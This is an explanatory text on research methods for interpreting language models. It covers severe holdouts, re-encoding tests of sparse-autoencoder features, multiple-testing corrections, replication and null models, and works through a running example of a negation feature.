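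Zhu found a reversal that depended on both the measure and the context. Zhu measured interference between merged tasks as a ratio. The numerator is the part of the output change that the sum of the separate tasks' effects does not account for, and the denominator is the tasks' main effect. Wrapping the prompts in an instruction template lowered this ratio when the model combined two tasks and raised it when the model combined six. The template kept the main effect constant to within 1 per cent while the numerator grew 111-fold. A researcher who predicts the direction of a ratio should therefore report the numerator and denominator separately.

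An average can also hide opposite effects on individual inputs. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push it towards some behaviour. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built these vectors with seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but often had the opposite effect on single inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports how often this happened, using 250 training and 500 evaluation samples per dataset. Steering had the opposite effect on 29 to 43 per cent of evaluation samples, depending on the prompt type, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets.

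When a vector raises a score on some inputs and lowers it on others, the sign of its average effect depends on which inputs the researcher collects. If the vector raises the score by one unit on 65 per cent of inputs and lowers it by one unit on the rest, the average effect is +0.3. In a new dataset where only 45 per cent of inputs respond as intended, the average is −0.1, even though the vector has the same effect on each kind of input. A condition for a claim about typical inputs should therefore limit the share of inputs that may move the wrong way, as well as set a threshold for the average.

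### The BERT interpretability illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning about this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They tried to interpret neurons in the language model BERT by reading the sentences that activated each neuron most strongly. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from a Wikipedia dataset were about historical events, and many began with a date. Those from a collection of novels were about people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

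Each dataset alone supported a clear interpretation. Two annotators both found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 80 per cent of the 25 neurons they examined, compared with 14 per cent of random sets of sentences. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Random directions in the activations also showed patterns in 82 per cent of cases, so a clear pattern was poor evidence that a neuron had a special role.

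Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the datasets, which occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. The most extreme sentences in any direction therefore come from a different part of the space in each dataset, and nearby sentences tend to be similar. The annotators also contributed, because some found patterns far more readily than others.

The study also contains reversals, although its main argument is about changes of meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. In the novels and the first Wikipedia dataset, 7.4 per cent of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend in both. The trend rose in both datasets for 3.0 per cent of pairs and fell in both for 2.9 per cent, so it must have reversed for the remaining 1.5 per cent,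 about a fifth of the pairs with a trend in both. For the two datasets drawn from Wikipedia, the same subtraction gives a reversal in only about 2 per cent of such pairs. Checking a trend on a similar dataset is therefore a much weaker test than checking it on a different one.

Some directions kept their meaning. In 1.9 per cent of the pairs, the word had a steady trend in all four datasets, far more than chance would produce, so the illusion doesn't show that BERT lacks stable features.

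### Choosing a severe enough holdout

The table ranks five kinds of held-out data by how much they differ from the discovery data, from least to most.

| What is new | Example for feature F | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Items | New sentences built on the old patterns | The effect does not come from a lucky choice of sentences |
| Templates | New sentence patterns and questions | The effect does not depend on one wording |
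| Whole categories | Negation by prefix ("unpaid"), absent from every earlier step | F represents negation in general |
| Training seeds | The same language model trained again from another random start | This kind of training tends to produce the mechanism |
| Models | A different family of language models | The mechanism is common across models |

The ranking is approximate, because the last two change the model and the others change the data. A mechanism could reappear in every retrained model and still fail on a new template, so a researcher who tests new models should also use new sentences. Her three SAEs don't count as new training seeds here, because all three were trained on the same language model's activations.

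A failure on a severe holdout does not always refute a modest claim. If F works on new sentences but fails on negating prefixes, the researcher must give up the claim that F represents negation. She can keep a narrower claim about "not" and "never", but only if she wrote down this consequence before the test.

She should also score each category separately. Her original condition used 1,000 new sentences, a third of them without "not" or "never". If D were 14 points on the sentences with those words and −3 on the rest, D would be about 8 points overall and the verdict would be "supported", even though the effect had reversed on a third of the sentences.

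### Leaving out continents and centuries

Holding out whole categories instead of random examples can change a result completely. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained linear probes to read the locations of places and the dates of historical figures from language models' activations, then tested the probes on randomly held-out names. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the analysis with 39,585 places and 37,539 figures. He then held out one continent or one of five blocks of death years at a time and trained the probe on the rest.

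The scores below are R², where 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score means worse than that guess. GloVe and Word2Vec give each word one fixed list of numbers, called a static word vector, based on the words that appear near it.

| Source of the probe's input | Latitude, random split | Latitude, continent held out | Death year, random split | Death year, period held out |
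|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | −0.22 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.75 | −0.31 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 | −0.40 | 0.43 | −0.16 |
| GloVe | 0.48 | −0.52 | 0.50 | −0.11 |

Random splits were an easy test because every country appeared in the training data. Using only a place's country, and predicting the average latitude of that country's training places, gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude. The probe on Llama-2 could therefore score well largely by recognising countries. Within countries, its predicted latitudes correlated with the true ones at only 0.35.

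The choice of layer could also have leaked information about the missing continent, because Barenholtz normally picked the layer that worked best on validation data containing places from every continent. For the grouped test, he instead fixed the layer in advance at 60 per cent of the model's depth.

The models may still have an internal map despite the negative scores. A probe trained without the Americas has to extrapolate to longitudes it has hardly seen, and a linear probe may do this badly even if the model represents them well. The results for death years show how much extrapolation matters. For Llama-2, the median error under random splits was 101 years. When a whole period was held out, the error was between 97 and 133 years for the three middle periods, which had training data on both sides, but 509 years for the earliest period and 337 for the latest. Barenholtz does not claim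 that language models lack world models, and he notes that larger models than Llama-2-7B might generalise better. His grouped test undermines the narrower inference that accuracy on randomly held-out places shows the probe has found one coordinate system for the whole world.

### A blind test on 300 new networks

The natural holdout for a claim about what training tends to produce is a set of newly trained networks. Bugaud's Predict-Intervene-Validate procedure, presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, includes this kind of holdout. He demonstrated it on Elman networks, simple recurrent networks that read a sequence step by step and carry a hidden state forward. The proposed mechanism involved hidden-state dimensions that do not vary with the input.

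The first stage requires the researcher to register a prediction before generating the test data. On 300 fresh networks, Bugaud's blind prediction achieved an AUROC of 0.97, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one 97 per cent of the time. At his registered cut-off, 97.8 per cent of the positive predictions were correct, and they included 92.0 per cent of the actual positive cases. Bugaud ruled out 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses using his registered thresholds.

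In the second stage, he altered the networks' weights while controlling for confounds, and this broke the hypothesised mechanism in all 393 trials. In the third stage, he tested whether the claim generalises by freezing every setting of the method and applying it at 12.5 times the original scale, where it succeeded in all 160 cases. If he had retuned the method for the new scale, he might have fitted the claim to the new data. If the 160 cases were independent, a true failure rate above about 2 per cent would be unlikely.

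However, these results concern one mechanism in one type of small network. Bugaud says the framework applies to any mechanistic claim about a population of networks, but his demonstration doesn't show that claims about language models would pass, or that testing them would be practical. Researchers can train hundreds of small recurrent networks with little compute, while Trott had only nine versions of each small language model. Someone studying a single large model usually has no retrained copies, and should limit her claim to that model.

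## Findings that disappear when the same content is encoded differently

Re-encoding changes the form of a case but keeps its content, so the researcher can compare two versions of the same case, whereas held-out sentences test a claim on new content. She can re-encode a text by changing its wording, template, language or division into tokens, for example by turning "The door is not locked" into "The door is unlocked". She can also re-encode the activations by training another SAE on them with a different seed, width (number of features) or type. Training another SAE changes only her description of the model and leaves the model's computation the same.

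| | New text, same content | New dictionary, same activations |
|---|---|---|
| What the claim about F predicts | F is active on both versions, and deleting it has a similar effect | The new dictionary has a feature with nearly the same direction, active on the same sentences |
| What counts as collapse | F falls silent on the new version, or deleting it no longer matters | No feature in the new dictionary matches F |

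*Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) combines two requirements. If Φ(x) is the model's representation of a text x and T(x) is a paraphrase of x, Φ(T(x)) should be close to Φ(x), but texts with different meanings should stay distinguishable. The second requirement is needed because a feature that is active on every sentence would meet the first.

### Features that seemed to detect reasoning

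*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested a common way of finding "reasoning features", in which researchers compare step-by-step reasoning with ordinary text and pick the SAE features that differ most between them. But step-by-step reasoning also contains many phrases like "wait" and "let us consider", so these features may only detect the phrases.

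Ma and colleagues took reasoning text from two collections, s1K (1,000 hard mathematics problems with worked reasoning) and General Inquiry (6,000 questions on many subjects), and ordinary text from the Pile, a large general collection. They recorded each feature's highest activation in passages of up to 64 tokens and ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between the averages for reasoning and ordinary text divided by their pooled standard deviation. The top 100 features for each combination of model, layer and reasoning collection became candidates.

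Ma and colleagues first looked for features that respond to cue words alone. For each candidate feature, they found the words that activated it most strongly and inserted a few of them, often three, into ordinary passages. They tried eight ways of inserting the words and kept the largest effect. If activation rose by an effect size (d) of at least 0.2, they classed the feature as at least weakly driven by tokens.

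The second test covered up to 20 of the remaining candidates in each combination. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, generated a hypothesis about what each feature detected and wrote two kinds of counterexample, five of each per round. The first kind was text that contained no reasoning but was expected to activate the feature. It counted as a success if activation exceeded half the feature's maximum on the original reasoning text. The second kind was strongly activating reasoning text, rewritten in a different style with the same meaning. It counted as a success if activation fell below 5 per cent of that maximum. The search stopped after three successes of each kind or after ten rounds, and Gemini then classified the feature as genuine or not.

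The table adds up the results for all layers and both collections, so a feature chosen from both collections counts twice.

| Model | Candidates | Activated by inserted words | Given the second test | Judged genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 600 | 402 (67%) | 117 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 600 | 498 (83%) | 91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 200 | 136 (68%) | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 200 | 150 (75%) | 37 | 0 |
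| Gemma 2 9B | 178 | 79 (44%) | 40 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 200 | 99 (50%) | 40 | 0 |

None of the 365 features in the second test survived. Ma and colleagues did not run that test on another 249 features that had passed the first. Wherever they tested only some of the features, they chose them at random, so few of the untested ones would probably have survived. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, they also ranked the candidates by two other measures, and again none survived.

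The first test gives stronger evidence for some models than for others. Inserted words had a large effect (d of at least 0.8) on 319 of the 600 candidates in Gemma 3 4B, but on only 3 of 200 in Gemma 2 2B. A weak response to cue words doesn't show that a feature detects nothing else. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, inserting words into ordinary text raised the candidates' mean activation from 417 to 550, close to their mean of 558 on reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so the words reproduced the strongest activations better than the typical ones.

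The second test was adversarial, because Gemini knew which words activated a feature and could avoid them. Three rewrites that did not activate the feature, out of as many as 50, could meet the requirement for rewrites, so even a feature that responded to 90 per cent of rewrites might have failed. In practice, most features missed a larger share. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, and three quarters of these needed no more than two rounds, or ten rewrites, so at least 30 per cent of the rewrites did not activate the feature.

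It is less certain that the rewrites preserved the reasoning. One original passage worked through a subtraction problem about Jane's stickers in the first person ("I need to examine the provided numbers"). The rewrite stated the subtraction impersonally, and a feature for arithmetic reasoning should still have activated on it. Another original described someone considering which areas of AI were advancing fastest. What appears to be its rewrite reports only the conclusion, that generative AI is advancing rapidly. Ma and colleagues do not describe a human check of the rewrites, so some that failed to activate the features may lack the reasoning.

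They also offer a theoretical reason why SAEs might favour cue words. Suppose that reasoning text shifts the activations by an amount a along one cue direction, and by a total of about b spread randomly over m other directions, because people can phrase the same reasoning in many ways. An SAE that pays a penalty λ for each unit of feature activity will keep a − λ/2 of the cue. The expected squared size of what it keeps from the other directions is at most

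b² √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b).

If a = b, λ = b/2 and m = 100, the cue keeps 56 per cent of its squared size and the varied part keeps at most 1.4 per cent. This calculation assumes an ideal dictionary and equal variation in every direction. It shows how sparsity could produce the experimental result, but not that it did.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by this kind of comparison. The models may still represent reasoning across many features at once, or in a way that no single direction captures.

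### How often features miss similar texts

A feature can fail against a determined adversary and still respond to most ordinary variations. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) estimated each feature's sensitivity, the probability that it activates on texts similar to those that already activate it. They collected 15 short activating texts for each feature, asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones, and counted how many activated the feature. They didn't give the model a description of the feature, because a bad description could have produced bad test texts.

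In an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, most of the tested features scored well on sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features that an automatic test rated highly interpretable, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Some of the 82 may have scored low by chance, since a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 will score 0.5 or less on ten texts about 15 per cent of the time, but chance is a poor explanation for the 23 lowest scores.

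Sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew. SAEs with 65,000 features averaged 0.92 to 0.94, while those with a million averaged 0.85 to 0.87. These averages exclude rare features and those that need a long context, which together made up 79 per cent of the sample in the largest SAEs. Tian and colleagues mention one known cause of missed texts, feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "mathematics" does not activate because a more specific one such as "algebra" activates instead.

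Unlike Ma and colleagues, Tian and colleagues had people check the test texts. These annotators compared each text with a feature's activating examples without knowing where the text came from. They rated 79 per cent of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83 per cent of texts that did activate it. They rated every text written for a different feature "unrelated" or "weakly related". Poor test texts therefore explain few of the failures.

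Other evidence suggests that many features do follow meaning. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared the features active in Gemma 3 27B on English sentences and on Russian paraphrases, which share neither script nor wording, and concluded that the features' encoding of meaning largely survives the change. This is compatible with Ma and colleagues' result, because the two sets of features can overlap substantially even if the particular features labelled "reasoning" depend on English phrases. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), adding context or a formatting wrapper to a prompt changed the set of active features more than small local edits did, so a researcher who varies only the wording of a sentence may miss a dependence on the template around it.

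### Matching features between dictionaries

To ask whether F survives in a new dictionary, a researcher needs a rule for recognising it there. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, build a score for whole dictionaries from it. They pair each feature in dictionary A with a different feature in dictionary B, choose the pairing M that gives the highest total similarity, and take the average:

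MCC(A, B) = (1/n) · max over M of Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|,

where the sum runs over the n pairs in M. If the best pairing of two three-feature dictionaries has similarities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, the score is 0.8. Song and colleagues call it the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) when both dictionaries come from separately trained SAEs.

TopK SAEs, which allow a fixed number of active features per token, scored about 0.80 on the small language model Pythia-160M. That is close to a best case, because Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest score. It is also an average, and scores differ greatly between common and rare features.

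| Activations per million tokens | Features | Mean similarity to match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

Similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model explain each feature in a pair and rate how similar the two explanations were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.28, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.71.

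Two SAEs trained on the same data can both find real features and still learn different dictionaries. Song and colleagues showed this with artificial data built from 80 known features. SAEs with room for 160 features recovered the known ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.95 against the true dictionary, but scored only 0.77 against each other because there were several acceptable ways to fill the extra places. When the data contained 800 features and the SAEs had room for only 80, the scores fell to 0.75 against the true dictionary and 0.60 against each other.

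In practice, larger dictionaries also agree less across training seeds. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8 per cent of features in 512-feature SAEs had a match in a same-sized SAE trained from another seed. The share fell to 87.0 per cent at 4,096 features and 54.5 per cent at 32,768. The largest SAEs also allowed twice as many active features, so dictionary size may not explain the whole drop. Of the features in the original 32,768-feature SAE, 48.5 per cent had a match in every larger dictionary.

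### Shared subspaces without shared features

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual SAE features reappear when only the starting weights change. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the same activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

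Removing unstable features harmed the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of automatic explanations of unstable features, compared with 11.3 per cent for stable features, so many unstable features seem to respond to fragments of words.

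As a group, however, the unstable features occupied a similar region of the activation space in every SAE. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked about as well on another, and the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features accounted for another SAE's unstable features nearly as well as for its own. Two SAEs can therefore share a subspace but divide it into different feature directions. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time.

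This makes it plausible that many unstable features are different descriptions of the same structure, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains all of them. The shared region is large, with an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of the whole space. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60 per cent of any direction's squared length, so a subspace should count as reproduced only if it does better than a random one of equal size.

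The proportion of stable features depends on the type of SAE. In the same GPT-2 layer, a standard SAE with about as many active features as the TopK SAE had 81 per cent stable features and only 0.3 per cent unstable ones. However, it explained 83 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for TopK. Song and colleagues found the opposite order on Pythia-160M, where TopK SAEs were among the most consistent. They used a different model and averaged over all features instead of applying a cut-off, and the standard SAE's many rarely active features lowered its average. A researcher who chose the SAE type and matching rule after seeing the results could therefore make the same feature look stable or unstable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives a bleaker summary than either study. It reports that often fewer than half of features stay the same across seeds, but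 that broader clusters of meaning may be more consistent.

### When collapse refutes a claim

Whether a finding's disappearance under a new encoding refutes a claim depends on how broad the claim was, as with the held-out negating prefixes. Sometimes the problem is the feature's label. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) note in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automatic explanations of features tend to be too broad. In that case, the feature can be reliable even though its description is wrong.

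A rewrite also has to preserve the property in question. "She never replied" and "She ignored the message" describe nearly the same event, but only the first is a negated sentence, so F's failure to activate on the second would be weak evidence against the finding. Freer rewrites make it easier to blame any failure on a change of meaning, so the researcher should decide which rewrites preserve the property before she measures F.

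A new dictionary may also split F into several features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that an SAE can score well on standard evaluations while dividing one of the network's features among several of its own. If F is an equal mixture of n perpendicular directions, its cosine similarity with each is 1/√n. At a threshold of 0.7, a split into two just passes (0.71) and a split into three fails (0.58), although nothing has disappeared from the model.

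The result of the original deletion experiment holds whether or not F has a counterpart in other SAEs. Subtracting F's contribution, as defined by the first SAE, still changes the model's answers as much as it did before. If F has no counterpart, the researcher can no longer claim that F is a natural unit of the model, but she can still claim that the model depends on this particular direction.

### Both tests applied to feature F

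The researcher prepares 400 negated sentences and rewrites each twice, once without the cue words and once with them. She uses the rewrites that keep the cue words to check whether rewriting alone disturbs F. She also adds 400 sentences that contain a cue word but don't deny the point in question, much as Ma and colleagues inserted cue words into ordinary text.

| Sentence | If F represents negation | If F detects "not" and "never" |
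|---|---|---|
| The door is not locked | Active | Active |
| The door is unlocked | Active | Silent |
| It is not true that the door is locked | Active | Active |
| Not only the door but also the window is locked | Silent | Active |

Before anyone runs F on these sentences, two annotators compare each rewrite with its original. The researcher includes some unrelated pairs to check whether the annotators are paying attention. She drops any pair that either annotator rejects, and any pair for which the unedited model answers "Is the door locked?" differently. If fewer than 300 pairs remain, the test can't be scored. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) used similar safeguards, reviewing every paraphrase manually and using a paraphrase of a different text as a negative control.

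The score in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* is how often a feature stays active on the true paraphrase minus how often it is active on the mismatched one.

Her own measure is retention, the percentage of originals activating F whose rewrites also activate it. She sets the threshold at 80 per cent and applies her usual verdict rule to the 95 per cent interval. F must also be active on fewer than 20 per cent of the sentences like the one about the window, which she judges by the same kind of interval. Because F could be active without affecting the answer, she uses the rewrites without cue words to recalculate D, the effect of deleting F compared with the control.

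Her original condition for the second test, which was to rerun her search in three SAEs, is too weak because a search always returns a best candidate, whether or not that candidate is F. She now trains 20 new SAEs and counts how many contain a feature with a cosine similarity to F of at least 0.7. Each SAE must first explain the activations on negated sentences to within two percentage points of the original SAE, since a worse one may have dropped F. She replaces any that fails before looking for F in it. She calls F reproducible if it has a match in 15 or more SAEs, not reproducible if it has a match in 5 or fewer, and otherwise calls the result inconclusive. A feature that reappears half the time would have only about a 2 per cent chance of reaching 15 matches, while one that reappears 90 per cent of the time would have about a 99 per cent chance.

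She also allows for F splitting into several features in the new SAE, but sets limits because a large enough group of features can rebuild almost any direction. A group counts as F's counterpart only if it has at most three features, their combination reaches a similarity of 0.9 with F, and groups of the same size do clearly worse at rebuilding her control feature. She writes down which claims she will give up if each test fails.

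| Result | What she gives up | What she may still claim |
|---|---|---|
| Retention fails only when the cue words go | F represents negation | F responds to "not" and "never" |
| Retention fails on both kinds of rewrite | F represents negation or detects the cue words in general | F responds to the original sentence patterns |
| Retention holds, but D falls below 5 points on the rewrites | The model uses F for negation in general | F is active on negated sentences, and the model uses it for some wordings |
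| F is not reproducible, but small groups rebuild it | F is a single unit | A small group of features carries what F carried |
| F is not reproducible, and small groups fail too | F is a unit that other SAEs would find | Deleting this direction changes the model's answers |

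## Significant features and dimensions that fail to replicate

The researcher found F by comparing thousands of features and keeping one. A search that large turns up impressive candidates even when there is nothing to find. The arithmetic is easiest to follow for the individual entries, or dimensions, of an activation. Gemma 2 2B, the model Richards studied, has 2,304 of them at each layer. Suppose the researcher tests whether each dimension's average differs between negated and plain sentences, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and that no dimension really differs.

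| Result | Calculation | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Significant in the first sample | 2,304 × 0.05 | 115 |
| Significant again in an independent sample | 115.2 × 0.05 | 6 |
| Significant again with the same sign | 5.76 × 0.5 | 3 |

She could truthfully report that 115 dimensions distinguish negated sentences and that three of them did so again, in the same direction, on new data, even though all of these results would be coincidences. Correlation between dimensions doesn't change the expected counts, but makes the actual counts vary more from study to study.

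### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each dimension's p-value has to fall below 0.05/2,304, or about 0.00002. The chance of any false positive in the whole search is then at most 5 per cent. However, an estimate has to lie about 4.25 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. A real effect of three standard errors would pass the uncorrected test 85 per cent of the time but the corrected one only 11 per cent.

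Holm's version gives the same protection and loses slightly less power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first failure. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect.)

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure tolerates some false positives and limits their expected share among the significant results, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. To keep this rate at or below q, a researcher takes three steps:

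1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the kth smallest with qk/m.
3. Find the largest k that passes, and declare the k smallest p-values significant.

The table shows the results of all three methods on ten invented tests at the 5 per cent level. The four omitted p-values are above 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
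| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.043 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

One result is significant under Bonferroni, two under Holm and five under Benjamini-Hochberg. The fourth result's p-value is above its Benjamini-Hochberg threshold, but the result still counts as significant because the fifth p-value is below its threshold. Benjamini-Hochberg's control of the false discovery rate is guaranteed for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation.

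False discovery rate control also covers only the list as a whole. If 100 features pass at a 5 per cent rate, about five may be false, and the procedure doesn't identify which. A researcher who then picks the feature with the most appealing label may run a much higher risk than 5 per cent of picking a false one. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) chose Holm because they planned to read the label of every significant feature and wanted strong protection for each one.

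### Replicating in a second sample

In split-sample replication, the researcher divides her sentences into two sets before looking at any results. She tests every dimension on the first set and records the sign of each significant effect. She then tests only the significant dimensions on the second set and counts those that are significant again with the same sign. To make a claim about an individual dimension, she also corrects for the number of dimensions she retested, which gives a much less strict threshold than correcting for all of them (0.05/115 instead of 0.05/2,304).

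Suppose 50 of the 2,304 dimensions have real effects, each equal to three standard errors at the planned sample size. The table gives the expected results for independent tests.

| Method | Real effects found | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| One sample, no correction | 43 | 113 |
| One sample, Bonferroni | 5 | 0.05 |
| One sample, Benjamini-Hochberg | 14 | 0.7 |
| Two samples, significant in both with the same sign | 36 | 3 |
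| Two samples pooled, Benjamini-Hochberg | 41 | 2 |

Replication reduces the share of false positives from 73 to 7 per cent. Pooling both samples and applying Benjamini-Hochberg once does slightly better, so replication is not the most efficient method when the number of tests is known. But replication also protects against uncounted searching, such as the layers and prompts the researcher tried before settling on this analysis. It can't remove a confound that both sets of sentences share.

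### Why the largest effects shrink

The second sample also gives a fairer estimate of each effect. If no dimension is related to negation and the researcher has 300 sentences, the largest of 2,304 independent correlations will typically be about 0.21. It is that large because she selected it from so many, and the same dimension's expected correlation in a new sample is zero.

Estimates of real effects are also inflated. In the example with 50 real effects, those that pass the uncorrected test have an average estimate of about 3.3 standard errors, which is 9 per cent too high. Those that pass Bonferroni average 4.7, which is 58 per cent too high, because an estimate usually needs a large upward error to pass the stricter threshold. Correction therefore reduces false positives but makes the remaining estimates less accurate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar problem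 in neuroscience, where non-independent analyses produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour.

An inflated estimate can also leave the replication underpowered. If the researcher takes the estimate of 4.7 at face value and chooses a sample size for the replication to give 90 per cent power, the actual power is about 54 per cent.

### Registering a minimum number of replications

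Some claims are about a group of dimensions, for example that some dimensions at this layer respond to negation. The researcher can then register the smallest number of replications that would support the claim and the number expected by chance. If n dimensions are carried forward, an average of 0.025n will replicate with the same sign by chance alone. For 115 dimensions that average is 2.9. A suitable minimum would be seven, because if the dimensions are independent, seven or more would replicate by chance about 3 per cent of the time.

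The minimum needs to be higher when dimensions are correlated. Suppose the dimensions came in groups of ten that always rose and fell together. The expected number would still be 2.9, but each group that replicated by chance would add ten to the count, so the count would reach seven about a quarter of the time. To allow for this, the researcher can shuffle the labels "negated" and "plain" within each sample and rerun the entire two-sample procedure, repeating both steps 1,000 times. She then sets the minimum at a count that fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffled runs reach.

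Reaching the minimum supports only the claim about the group. If exactly seven dimensions replicate when about three would be expected to by chance, much of the list may still be false positives.

### Null models

Shuffled labels are one example of a null model. A null model is a version of the experiment from which the researcher has removed whatever her claim depends on, so different null models test different claims.

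| Null model | What the researcher changes | What a similar result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Shuffles "negated" and "plain" | The search finds equally good features for meaningless categories |
| Random directions | Replaces F with a random direction of equal size | Any disturbance of that size has this effect |
| Untrained network | Gives the network random weights | Training did not produce the result |
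| Partly frozen SAE | Fixes part of the SAE at random values | The score does not depend on what that part would have learned |

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a random baseline in *Everyone Was Right*, which tests whether information about words and information about grammatical classes share directions in language models. They projected each measured effect onto 200 random subspaces of the same dimension to find the overlap expected by chance.

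*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a general test. The researcher repeats her whole method on B null models and calculates

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as hers) / (B + 1).

With 20 null models, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048, which is low enough for a single claim at the 0.05 level. Testing 2,304 dimensions separately with a Bonferroni correction would take 46,079 null models. A method that needs fewer null models is to record the largest effect across all dimensions in each null run and compare the largest observed effect with those maxima. This also accounts for correlation between the dimensions.

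The paper's experiments show why the choice of null model matters. Probes on every layer of a trained BERT model predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish the probes on any layer from probes on 100 copies of the model with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the untrained copies. An untrained network still passes on information about which words it received, and a probe can often predict the label from that. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't solve this problem, because the probe's accuracy really is above chance.

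A third experiment, on how Pythia-160M represents the locations of places, used null models that kept the trained word embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and randomised the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the last random layer. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had helped in this case.

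### SAEs with frozen random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) applies the same idea to SAEs. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. The paper compares 73,728-feature SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with three restricted versions. One kept its decoder fixed at random directions, another kept its encoder fixed, and a "soft-frozen" version kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

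The table gives average scores over three seeds for one SAE type, BatchTopK, with about 160 active features per token. Probing accuracy measures how well the best single feature predicts a property such as sentiment, and guessing would score 0.50. The editing score is high if changing features alters one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

| | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
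|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.852 | 0.570 | 0.785 | 0.475 |
| Probing accuracy, one feature | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.659 | 0.638 |
| Probing accuracy, five features | 0.849 | 0.797 | 0.723 | 0.731 |
| Editing score | 0.720 | 0.554 | 0.728 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on an automatic interpretability test, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, and that current metrics are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. For probing, they suggest that some of the tens of thousands of features will correlate with any concept by chance, which is another case of the multiple-testing problem.

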